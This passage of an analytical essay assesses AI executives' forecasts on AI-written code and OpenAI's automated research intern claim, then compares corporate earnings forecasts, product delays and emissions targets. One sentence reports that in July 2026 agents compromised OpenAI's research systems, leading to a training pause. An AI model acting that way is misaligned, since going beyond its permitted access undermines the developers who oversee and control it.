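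Judged by merged code at Anthropic, the forecast was a near miss rather than a clear one. The shift to AI-written code came too late to make the forecast right, but calling it "wrong" leaves out how close it came.

The forecast could have come true on time only if the count includes scripts and experiments at Anthropic. Nobody published such a measurement in September 2025, and making one would have been hard because people don't record every script they run only once. Amodei's figure of "70, 80, 90%" from that month is consistent with the forecast being either right or wrong.

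Amodei said only that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026. By then, it was not writing essentially all of the world's code, or all of Anthropic's merged code. A fair grader would hold this against him much less than the 90 percent forecast, because he stated it less firmly.

The probability that receivers recognise a miss, *q*, was high for the worldwide reading, since journalists and amateur graders recognised the miss within months. It was much lower for the reading limited to Anthropic's merged code. Establishing that miss at the time took a researcher with friends inside the company, and receivers still had to weigh his estimate against a chief executive saying "absolutely true".

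### Late or wrong

Amodei's defenders can point out that he was right about a surprising change at Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in fifteen months. Anyone who dismissed his forecast as salesmanship in March 2025 and expected the share to stay below a third was much further off about Anthropic than he was.

The narrow reading is also more relevant to research automation. The feedback loop that worries people takes place at the companies that build AI models, so Anthropic's own share of AI-written code is better evidence about it than the share at banks and supermarkets. A government official who took the forecast as a warning that AI would soon do much of the programming at AI companies would have been well informed, though about a year early.

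Students and employers deciding what to do about programming jobs, however, needed the worldwide figure, and Amodei's forecast misled them badly. The 20 to 30 percent given by IBM's Krishna was much closer to the *Science* study's 29 percent. Which of the two men had better judgement therefore depends almost entirely on whose code one counts.

If Claude's share of merged code reached 90 percent between May and September 2026, it did so 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had given six months as the upper limit. The delay of eight to twelve months looks short, but it means the change took two to three times as long as he said it would. Greenblatt, a critic of the forecast, had guessed 9 to 15 months, so on a strict count he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

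Anthropic also predicted, about two years ahead, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Someone correcting that date in light of the late code forecast could add a year and expect powerful AI by early 2028, or triple the time and expect it by early 2031. One late forecast can't show which correction is better.

Critics object more to Amodei's narrowing of the claim than to the delay. In March 2025 he spoke of "the world" and "the code". By September the claim was about Anthropic, in October it was about Anthropic and some of its partners, and by early 2026 it was only that 90 percent had "happened, at least at some places". One small start-up whose founders wrote no code themselves would have satisfied that last version, so it could hardly have failed. The places it covers also include Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and has strong reason to use them first.

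Amodei says people misunderstood him, and he has a point where engineers' jobs are concerned. But this doesn't answer Greenblatt and ITPro, who checked his forecast most carefully. Both judged the claim he had actually made, comparing it with the share of code that AI was writing, and found that the forecast fell short.

Greenblatt thought Amodei probably had only a vague sense of the figure and expressed it in a way that favoured him. That explanation is more charitable than calling the claim a lie, and it fits the September range of 70 to 90 percent. But Amodei called the forecast true when AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, and that is a better reason to doubt his next dated prediction than the failure of this one.

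### Zuckerberg's forecast for Meta

In April 2025, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for Meta's Llama projects by October 2026 at the latest. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as adding "And I don't mean autocomplete", so the few words a tool suggests while a programmer types don't count.

He made a similar forecast in the same month with a shorter deadline. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project, probably within the next year. "Development" could include design and testing as well as code, so this forecast may be harder to meet despite its lower threshold.

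Both dates have passed, and Meta does not appear to have published a figure that would settle either forecast. The forecast about Llama code probably came true. AI was writing about half of the code at Anthropic by October 2025 and at Google by 2026, and a Meta team building coding agents had at least as much reason to use them as the average Google engineer. But this is an inference from other companies, and Meta's team could have been slower.

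Zuckerberg's wording was much safer than Amodei's. He named the projects, set the threshold at half the code, and allowed at least twice as long. If Amodei had said in March 2025 that AI would write most of Anthropic's merged code within 12 to 18 months, he would have been right with months to spare, given the same underlying progress. Counting hits and misses while ignoring how bold each forecast was would therefore reward Zuckerberg for making the more cautious one.

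Zuckerberg has also received little visible credit for a forecast that probably came true. Observers can't trust him more for a success they don't know about. Meta could change that by publishing one figure, provided the figure supports the forecast.

### Amodei's forecast about software engineers' work

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei made a bolder prediction. According to Nolan, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027.

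Speaking to Patel, he explained the difference from his earlier forecast by describing a series of stages. AI first writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90 percent of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and after that all of today's tasks. In the last stage, which he expects but did not date, demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent. The Davos forecast belongs somewhere around the third and fourth stages.

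A list of tasks is an improvement because it is harder to satisfy with a lot of unimportant code. But Amodei gave Patel a different timetable for what sounds like the same thing. He thought AI would be able to do "end-to-end coding" in "one or two years", which means between early 2027 and early 2028. That period begins roughly when the Davos window ends, so if January 2027 passes without the milestone, he can answer critics who cite the Davos forecast by pointing to the longer timetable.

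According to Anthropic's data, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude did the grading. Engineers still set the goals and reviewed the results, and this review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic also had Claude check proposed code automatically. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past failures of its website, the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs responsible.

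In September 2026, Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That is far from "most", but leading research is harder than completing engineering tasks, so Claude's share of the tasks could be much higher.

As of early December 2026, the forecast is still unresolved. "Most" could turn out to be right at Anthropic if one counts the tasks Claude finishes after an engineer assigns them, but "all" will be hard to defend as long as people have to review the code. Amodei was speaking of the whole industry, where there is less evidence and adoption has been slower.

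Outsiders will again depend on Anthropic for much of the evidence, and even giving evaluators good access doesn't fully solve that problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

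Anthropic has less need for secrecy on the question about engineers' work. It could draw a random sample of the engineering tasks it completed in January 2027 and report how many Claude finished without a person changing the code. That figure would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models. If the company announced the counting rule before drawing the sample, Amodei could not choose a more favourable rule afterwards.

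## OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a target for research automation in October 2025 and said in September 2026 that it had met the target. Hardly anyone says the company missed the deadline, but critics question whether it could have, because Altman and Pachocki presented the target without saying how to test whether it had been met.

### What Altman and Pachocki promised

On the livestream, before giving any dates, Pachocki said he measured progress by how long people would need to do the tasks a model can do. He put the models of October 2025 at about five hours, citing their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He then said OpenAI was planning for automated interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. Altman restated this more loosely as "sort of an intern-level AI research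 assistant".

Pachocki's version is about the effect on OpenAI's researchers, so a tool that only repaired broken training runs overnight might satisfy it without resembling an intern. Altman's is about a level of ability, which a system could reach while still needing so much supervision that it saved nobody any time. Neither man gave a number or a list of tasks, or said who would judge the result. Altman's "plausible" is also vague, since it could mean a 30 percent chance or a 70 percent one.

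Some people who worry about AI safety were glad to have the dates anyway. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the dates first among the parts of the livestream that mattered to that community, and welcomed OpenAI's decision to share its plans at all.

OpenAI had several chances to define "intern" before the deadline. In June 2026 it proposed that US law require AI companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The proposal also called for independent audits, according to Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*, a Korean guide to OpenAI's figures. In July, The Information reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had compared the company's model GPT-5.6 with human interns. Such a comparison is the most natural test of an "intern-level"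 system, because a laboratory can give both the same projects, but OpenAI did not use it two months later.

### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI defined a research intern as one that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of those tasks would keep an experienced person busy for "a few days". This definition is not obviously lenient. If a few days means three working days, or 24 working hours, OpenAI was claiming a time horizon nearly five times as long as the one Pachocki had given eleven months earlier, and for research rather than contest problems.

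Most of the evidence concerned how much OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Park puts the median researcher's use at $0 a day in the first week of January and $601 a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Among the heaviest-using tenth, daily use exceeded $7,000. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

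OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company had much more computing power by then. It said attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the output. Measuring the amount of output probably understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one paragraph, while the code for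 the next project may take thousands of lines. Even so, OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The success rates are the most relevant figures for an automated intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. The success rate rose between January and July in several bands of task length, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention.

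OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and said that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these figures suggest. It also counted everyone in the research organisation, including project managers, as a "researcher", so the median user may not design experiments.

### Use and ability

The 3.1 figure became the headline number, but it measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. If one researcher's agent solves a problem in an hour and another's agents fail at it for three eight-hour days, the second researcher adds 24 times as much to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise said that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

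Spending is no better a measure of ability, since it rises whenever people switch to a more expensive model. Heavy use is still some evidence of ability, because skilled people with deadlines don't usually keep delegating work to a tool that wastes their time. But the researchers don't pay for the agents, and their employer wants the technology used.

OpenAI's follow-up, published on 18 November, came closer to measuring ability because it estimated how often agents finished tasks without intervention. The table combines the September figures with figures from the follow-up, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

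| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median use per researcher per day | just over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Median spending quadrupled in about two months, but this doesn't mean the agents became four times as able. Success rates rose more slowly but still improved a great deal in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that part of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. OpenAI had also changed its method since September, so the two sets of success rates can't be combined into one trend.

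Agents' success rates varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. An intern with these success rates would be very useful to a team that monitors training runs but a burden to one that writes that code.

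### Tasks of a few days

OpenAI's figures support two parts of its definition well. Agents carried out many well-defined tasks, and they worked under human direction. The evidence for the "a few days" part is much weaker, because the longest tasks for which OpenAI discusses interventions would take a person four to eight hours, or one working day at most.

Longer tasks may also be too rare to show up in such data. OpenAI's chart of success rates leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A LessWrong reader who asked why two of OpenAI's charts disagreed learned that one shows single months and the other an average from January to July. The data come from a random 2 percent of conversations, so if the minimum applies to that sample, researchers would have to start about 2,500 conversations on three-day tasks in a single month for those tasks to appear in the monthly chart.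 The minimum sensibly keeps out noise, but it makes the chart least informative about long tasks, which matter most for the claim.

The intervention rate does not by itself contradict the claim, because OpenAI said "under human direction", and supervising an intern normally includes occasional corrections. OpenAI's statistic also counts a task as assisted whether the researcher typed one short correction or intervened ten times. But the rate does limit how much agents could have done alone. If more than half of the successes needed help, agents completed fewer than half of the tasks unassisted, even if every task succeeded.

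The October rates allow two rough guesses about a task of three working days. The odds of unassisted success fall by 37 percent between the two-to-four-hour band and the four-to-eight-hour band. If they keep falling by that proportion each time the length doubles, agents would finish about 17 percent of three-day tasks without help. But suppose that a three-day task consists of four six-hour pieces, all of which must succeed. The chance is then

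$$0.35^4 \approx 1.5\%.$$

The gap between these guesses is large, so success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones. The second guess also shows how much a human director adds. If a researcher checks each piece and has the agent redo the ones that fail, a piece takes about three attempts on average and the whole task about eleven. This may work well when attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot, but it works badly when a wrong result looks right, which is common in AI research.

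OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded, because its definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks and sets no success rate or limit on help. One example of a three-day task, with the instructions, interventions and result, would have supported the claim better than the spending figures did.

Stronger evidence of ability came a month later, on 6 October, when OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised fourteen others. The withdrawals followed the discovery of a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The rest of the collection makes it hard to doubt that OpenAI's best model could by then solve well-defined problems that take skilled people much longer than a few days. But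 mathematics involves few of the broken servers and ambiguous measurements that take up much of an AI researcher's week, and the model that produced the proofs may not have been the system that OpenAI called an intern.

### Did the intern speed up research?

In Pachocki's original wording, the interns were also supposed to accelerate OpenAI's researchers, a test the September definition left out. OpenAI said its figures were consistent with "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were accelerating its researchers. The November follow-up added a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

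Taken literally, the answer about staff means that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

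This is decent evidence that the agents helped, but weak evidence about how much. METR examined a similar question at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment either, but the people making the estimate did not work for Anthropic.

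### Reactions

News organisations were careful to attribute the claim to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics", and Engadget's headline was *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Coverage of Anthropic's code share had been less careful, with headlines using the larger and less certain number.

Gear Live was harsher, writing that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade", on evidence that was mostly about spending. It also pointed out how much the definition depends on its qualifiers, which require a well-defined task, a person to steer, and work that takes days rather than months.

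The order of events matters more to this objection than who did the measuring. Someone who defines success after seeing the results can pick the definition that fits them. Suppose there were five reasonable definitions of an intern in October 2025, and OpenAI had a 40 percent chance of satisfying each. If the chances were independent, the company would satisfy at least one of them with probability

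$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

Real definitions overlap, so the true advantage would be smaller, and there is no evidence that OpenAI picked a definition to suit its results. But outsiders can't rule that out, so they learn much less from the success than they would have if OpenAI had published a test in advance.

OpenAI also had commercial uses for the figures. *The work now within reach*, an OpenAI post about how customers can get more value from AI by spending more on it, repeated the 3.1 figure as an example from the company's own staff.

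Others thought the company deserved credit. A researcher who had joined OpenAI the week before wrote on LessWrong that they were happy to see "this level of transparency" and hoped other companies would copy it. New employees are hardly neutral, but another reader in the thread, who disliked the post's lofty opening enough to close the page twice, was still glad to have some of the information in it. The programmer Willison (2026) did not find the rise of agents at OpenAI unusual, remarking that 2026 had been the same for pretty much everyone.

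The case for OpenAI rests mostly on what it chose to publish, including unfavorable results that a company interested only in praise would have left out. It gave a date in public, returned to the prediction in the first week of the month it had named, and explained how it had measured its progress. It reported the intervention rate and the small share of planning, which critics now use against it. It then published a second set of results that included a 25 percent success rate.

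OpenAI could have missed the target. In January the median researcher hardly used agents, and in March agents finished only 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. If progress had stopped there, OpenAI would have struggled to persuade even its own staff that it had a capable intern. Outsiders could have detected a bad failure but had no way to detect a narrow one, which is the kind a company would be most tempted to announce as a success.

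### A test that OpenAI could have written in advance

OpenAI could have set a usable criterion without much foresight. In October 2025 it could have announced that in August 2026 it would take the first 50 well-defined tasks that its research managers expected to take two to four days. It would give an agent the same written instructions a new intern would get and allow up to an hour of human help per task. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had done the work would decide whether it was acceptable. If at least 25 results passed, OpenAI would have met its goal of building an automated research intern. It would publish the count either way.

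If the tasks were chosen by a rule instead of listed a year ahead, nobody could train a model on the answers. With fifty tasks, the estimate of the agents' true success rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but the number of successes would still settle whether OpenAI had met its target.

Pachocki's promise of faster research has to be tested differently. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such a test. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone the same task of making a training script run faster. Participants had eight hours of their own active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

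OpenAI could have promised the same comparison between its October 2025 and September 2026 agents, and said how large a speed-up it would count as meaningful. This design separates the model's contribution from people's enthusiasm for using it, which none of the spending figures can do. However, it compares two models with each other and not with working unaided, and a researcher who optimises scripts 1.8 times as fast may not finish a whole project much sooner.

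A test fixed a year ahead can miss what turns out to matter. Few people in 2025, for example, would have thought of empty office hours as a sign of progress. A company can address this by keeping the original test and reporting unexpected benefits alongside it.

### The March 2028 researcher

OpenAI has kept the date that Pachocki gave for its next target, but it has described the target in several ways.

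| When | What OpenAI described | Role left for people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Pachocki | a "fully automated" researcher, "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" | none mentioned |
| October 2025, Altman | "a legitimate AI researcher" | not specified |
| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | AI doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | working in tandem with AI |
| September 2026, OpenAI | an automated researcher that advances "deep learning and alignment" | supervising |

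The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described the June version as backing away from full autonomy. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since it said in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. But it has not said which version it will use.

"A significant fraction" is particularly easy to meet. Agents run for 5.7 workdays for each human workday, so they already account for 85 percent of the hours worked in OpenAI's research organisation. By that measure OpenAI met the target about a year and a half early, but if the measure is who decides what to work on, it had barely started as of August. Anthropic's figure falls between these extremes, with Claude "leading" 26 percent of research, up from under 1 percent in February. It counts tasks in which Claude does most of the work from a broad instruction under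 supervision, weighted by the time people would need, though Claude supplies some of the ratings.

Agents may well be able to do most well-defined tasks by 2028. Their odds of completing four-to-eight-hour tasks unassisted rose about 3.6-fold between March and October 2026. At that rate of growth, agents would complete over 90 percent of such tasks by the deadline. That would make them excellent interns, but a researcher also has to find the questions worth asking. OpenAI could test for this by counting the improvements it adopts in its next main model and reporting how many an agent proposed, tested and wrote up. The interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that agents have already done all three for at least one improvement.

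A criterion for 2028 would also have to allow for delays made for safety. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. On the day OpenAI announced the intern, Pachocki argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported with some irony. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it deliberately slowed down, punishing it for the miss would discourage the restraint that people want from it.

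The same exception could become an excuse. OpenAI's own data suggest that limited restrictions slow its research little overall. When it tightened security around the Astra model in August, the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that wants credit for a safety delay should therefore announce the pause and a new date when the pause begins, rather than offer it as an explanation in April 2028.

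The longer OpenAI waits to write the test, the harder it will be to write. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI changed how it estimates success between September and November, and EconoTimes noted that the company gave no date for another update. If OpenAI chose one method now and kept reporting the results, outsiders would have more than a year of comparable figures by the deadline, and could judge the automated researcher without relying on a definition published that day.

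## What missed forecasts and targets cost outside AI

Companies have published profit forecasts, launch dates and environmental targets for decades, and researchers have measured what happened to those that missed them. Managers who issue inaccurate profit forecasts lose influence and sometimes their jobs, and companies that announce a product delay lose part of their market value. But researchers detected no penalty for companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets.

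### Bias in earnings forecasts

A manager's forecast of this year's earnings per share ought to be unusually honest, because investors can compare it with audited accounts within months. In Stocken's model, a patient manager in this position almost always tells the truth.

*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) examined 955 forecasts that 600 US-listed companies made between 1996 and 2000. It used each company's first forecast of its annual earnings, made on average 191 days before the end of the year. To measure how easily investors could detect a manager's bias, Rogers and Stocken combined five signs that earnings were hard to predict, including disagreement among analysts and the width of the range the manager gave. They reasoned that bias is hardest to detect when earnings are hard to predict, because an honest manager could easily have missed too.

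Where earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial distress made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, as one would expect of managers who want to keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms made more pessimistic forecasts, perhaps to discourage new competitors. Self-interest explains these two results together better than luck does. Distressed companies could have made honest forecasts and then had bad luck, but companies in concentrated industries would also have to have had unusually good luck.

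These companies all published audited accounts under the same securities laws, yet they biased their forecasts more when they were less likely to be caught. This supports the earlier argument that much depends on *q*, the probability that receivers recognise a miss. It also shows that auditing outcomes isn't enough if nobody can tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one.

Rogers and Stocken concluded that market forces alone did not deter self-serving forecasts. A 1995 US law protected companies from lawsuits over forecasts made in good faith, and its opponents called it a "license to lie". Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the results raised questions about the law but that one small study was not enough reason to change it. Rogers and Stocken published a revised version of the paper in 2005.

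Investors allowed for some of the bias. When a forecast was higher than analysts expected, the share price rose less if the company's circumstances suggested that its manager was being optimistic. Forecasts that were lower than expected were just as biased, but investors initially took them at face value, and the share price corrected over the following 30 trading days. If people treat AI predictions in the same way, they will be suspicious of early dates and too trusting of late ones.

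The evidence on fundraising is more encouraging than the earlier example of a $60 billion share offering suggests. Rogers and Stocken left fundraising out of their study because Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found in 1995 that forecasts were unbiased when companies were seeking finance. They attributed this to the severe threat of lawsuits then, a different deterrent from reputation. That threat may deter executives less when they are selling their own shares. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Study finds net benefits of properly done management forecasts of earnings*, a 2009 review of the research, managers appear to issue more good-news forecasts when they are among the sellers in an offering.

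### The value of an accurate record

*Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (Hutton and Stocken, 2021) examines whether investors remember how a company's earlier forecasts turned out. The review describes a 2007 version, which found that share prices responded more strongly to forecasts from companies that had forecast accurately and often. These companies could move prices even with forecasts far from what investors expected. The review adds that when a company has a strong reputation, investors often react so fully to the forecast that the price doesn't move when the earnings come out.

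Managers also have records of their own. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* matches individual managers to companies and finds that stock prices respond more strongly to a manager's forecasts when the manager's past forecasts were accurate and when investors are more uncertain. Hiring a new chief executive may therefore give a company a fresh start, as the sceptics suspect, but the executive also has a reason to protect a record that future investors will look at.

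These studies are the best support for the view that reputation has value. A company with a poor record has a harder time persuading investors, and stock traders use the term "liar's discount" for the lower share price of a company whose management has lost analysts' trust. However, some businesses are more predictable than others, so an accurate record partly reflects circumstances. Investors may also care more about consistency than accuracy, because they can correct for a manager whose forecasts are always too high by the same amount.

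Reputation can also be repaired. *Forecast withdrawals and reporting reputation* (2022) compares managers who withdrew an earnings forecast with those who revised it or didn't update it. Withdrawing a forecast immediately lowered the share price, but managers who had done so were more credible once they resumed forecasting. The other managers gained no credibility. The study compares changes in each group's credibility over time, which helps rule out that managers who withdrew forecasts had always been more trusted.

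If this applies to AI, a leader who has lost confidence in a date should say so plainly rather than adjust the prediction. In June 2026, OpenAI described its automated researcher in softer terms, which looks more like a revision than a withdrawal. Amodei neither revised nor withdrew his forecast about code. According to Stocken, investors will probably accept a gap between forecast and result if the manager can point to specific circumstances that explain it, and they may more readily believe the next forecast from a manager who regularly explains such gaps.

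### How companies avoid the penalty

The 2009 review also reports less welcome responses to the penalty for missing a forecast. Managers who give analysts guidance tend to leave them with expectations that are too low, which makes a miss less likely. Some managers who have published a forecast adjust their accounts to meet it. The closest equivalent in AI is a company choosing its definition of success after seeing the results.

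Other companies stop forecasting. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied companies that publicly gave up quarterly forecasts, and found that most did so after a period of poor performance and that analysts' forecasts then became less accurate. Houston, Lev and Tucker found that companies that stopped generally disclosed less about other matters too, although critics of quarterly forecasts had hoped they would talk more about the long term.

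Greenblatt and other advocates of scoring fear this will happen in AI. The penalty improves the forecasts of some managers, who want to keep the influence that comes with accuracy. But it also affects which companies keep forecasting, since those with bad news have the most to gain from silence. A scorecard that covered only companies still making predictions would not show this effect.

### When boards dismiss the forecaster

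Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012) found in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover* that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to leave when their companies' forecasts had been less accurate, whether too high or too low. This applied mainly to chief executives who were not well entrenched.

Lee and his co-authors conclude that boards treat accuracy as a sign of ability, since someone who can't predict what will happen to the business may not be able to manage it. If boards were punishing dishonest salesmanship instead, forecasts that were too low should have done less harm than forecasts that were too high. The models of reputation described earlier are mostly about whether a sender is honest, but the penalty for inaccurate forecasts also applies to honest people with poor judgement. It would also apply to an AI leader whose dates turned out to be much too late.

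The penalty probably wouldn't reach many AI leaders. Boards seem to forgive inaccurate forecasts when the company is doing well, and a founder with voting control, such as Zuckerberg, is very hard to remove. Boards also need clear expectations to judge a chief executive against. *Impact of firm performance expectations on CEO turnover and replacement* (Farrell and Whidbee, 2003) found that boards focus on how far a company's results depart from expectations, especially when many analysts follow the company or agree about its earnings. Forecasters still disagree by years about when AI will automate research, so a board can't easily tell whether a missed date reflects poor judgement or a difficult question.

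Publishing a forecast may add only a little to the risk of dismissal that managers already face for disappointing results. Mergenthaler, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, whose work the 2009 review also describes, found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs after failing to meet the market's expectations, whether or not they had made a forecast themselves, and slightly more likely still if they had.

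### Late products

Launch dates resemble AI predictions more than earnings forecasts do, because a company has to build something that doesn't exist yet to meet them. Companies often miss these dates. Bayus, Jain and Rao examined 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent arrived more than three months late.

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that had publicly announced a delay to a new product. They measured how much each company's share price moved around the announcement beyond what would normally be expected. On average, the companies lost 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119 million in 1991 dollars. The loss varied with the company's size, how diversified it was and how competitive its industry was. Singhal said in a Georgia Tech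 press release that the effect was negative regardless of the stage of development at which the delay occurred. He and Hendricks thought that drug, hardware and software companies were particularly exposed.

The 5.25 percent loss is large, but only part of it can come from lost trust. If a product accounts for a third of a company's value and a delay wipes out 10 percent of the profit it would have made, the company is worth 3.3 percent less even if investors trust its next date as much as they trusted this one. Doubts about the company's honesty or competence could then explain only about 2 percentage points of the loss.

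In another respect the figure may be too low. If investors already thought a delay as likely as not, the share price would have reflected half of the damage before the announcement. A further fall of 5.25 percent would then mean that the company was worth about 10 percent less than if the product had been on time. By the same logic, missing an AI date that nobody believed would not move a share price, even if it confirmed people's low opinion of the speaker.

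All 101 companies had also admitted to the delay. The sample excludes any company that let a launch date pass without comment, so Hendricks and Singhal measured what a miss costs once it is public. Customers usually notice when they can't buy a promised product, which limits how long a company can stay silent, but nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed if its automated intern had been two months late.

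### Emissions targets for 2020

Companies found it much easier to stay silent about emissions. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that they had met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported a miss | 88 | 8% |
| Published no outcome that the researchers could find | 320 | 31% |

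Among the companies that reported an outcome, 88 percent had succeeded. If all the companies in the last row had missed their targets, the true success rate would be 61 percent. Someone who counted only reported outcomes could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable these companies were.

Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 climate target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then, the airline had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

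Few of the companies that reported a miss drew attention to it. Lu and her co-authors found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. In them, 26 companies acknowledged that they had not fully met the target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None issued a press release about it. The media covered three of the 88 misses, all at companies that had admitted them, and none of the targets that disappeared.

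Journalists also largely ignored the successes, writing 14 articles about the targets that 633 companies had met. Hardly anyone was checking what had happened to any of these targets, so journalists weren't protecting the companies that failed.

The researchers then looked for consequences and found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes. They also found no significant harm to the companies that missed their targets, as measured by shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, they could have overlooked a small penalty, but probably not one as large as the penalty for late products. If shares typically moved by 3.5 percent for unrelated reasons over the same days, the average for 88 companies would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and a fall of 5.25 percent would be obvious.

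Most investors probably never heard about these broken promises, so that comparison doesn't show that they were indifferent to them. In the earlier formula, a patient company that is certain to be found out is deterred from any exaggeration worth less than 9*V*, the value of nine years of trust. If the chance of being found out is three in 88, the limit falls to about 0.3*V*, or less than four months of trust.

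Setting a target, on the other hand, brought immediate benefits. Companies promoted their new targets, the media covered them widely, and some environmental rating agencies treated them as good news. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target, let it lapse, and benefit again by announcing another. Lu and her co-authors propose that companies set a date for reporting outcomes, as they do for earnings, and that independent organisations track targets that disappear.

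Zuckerberg's predictions about AI-written code at Meta would count as disappeared under this scheme, even if they came true. OpenAI did much better by returning to its intern goal in the month it had named.

### How listeners treat confident advisers

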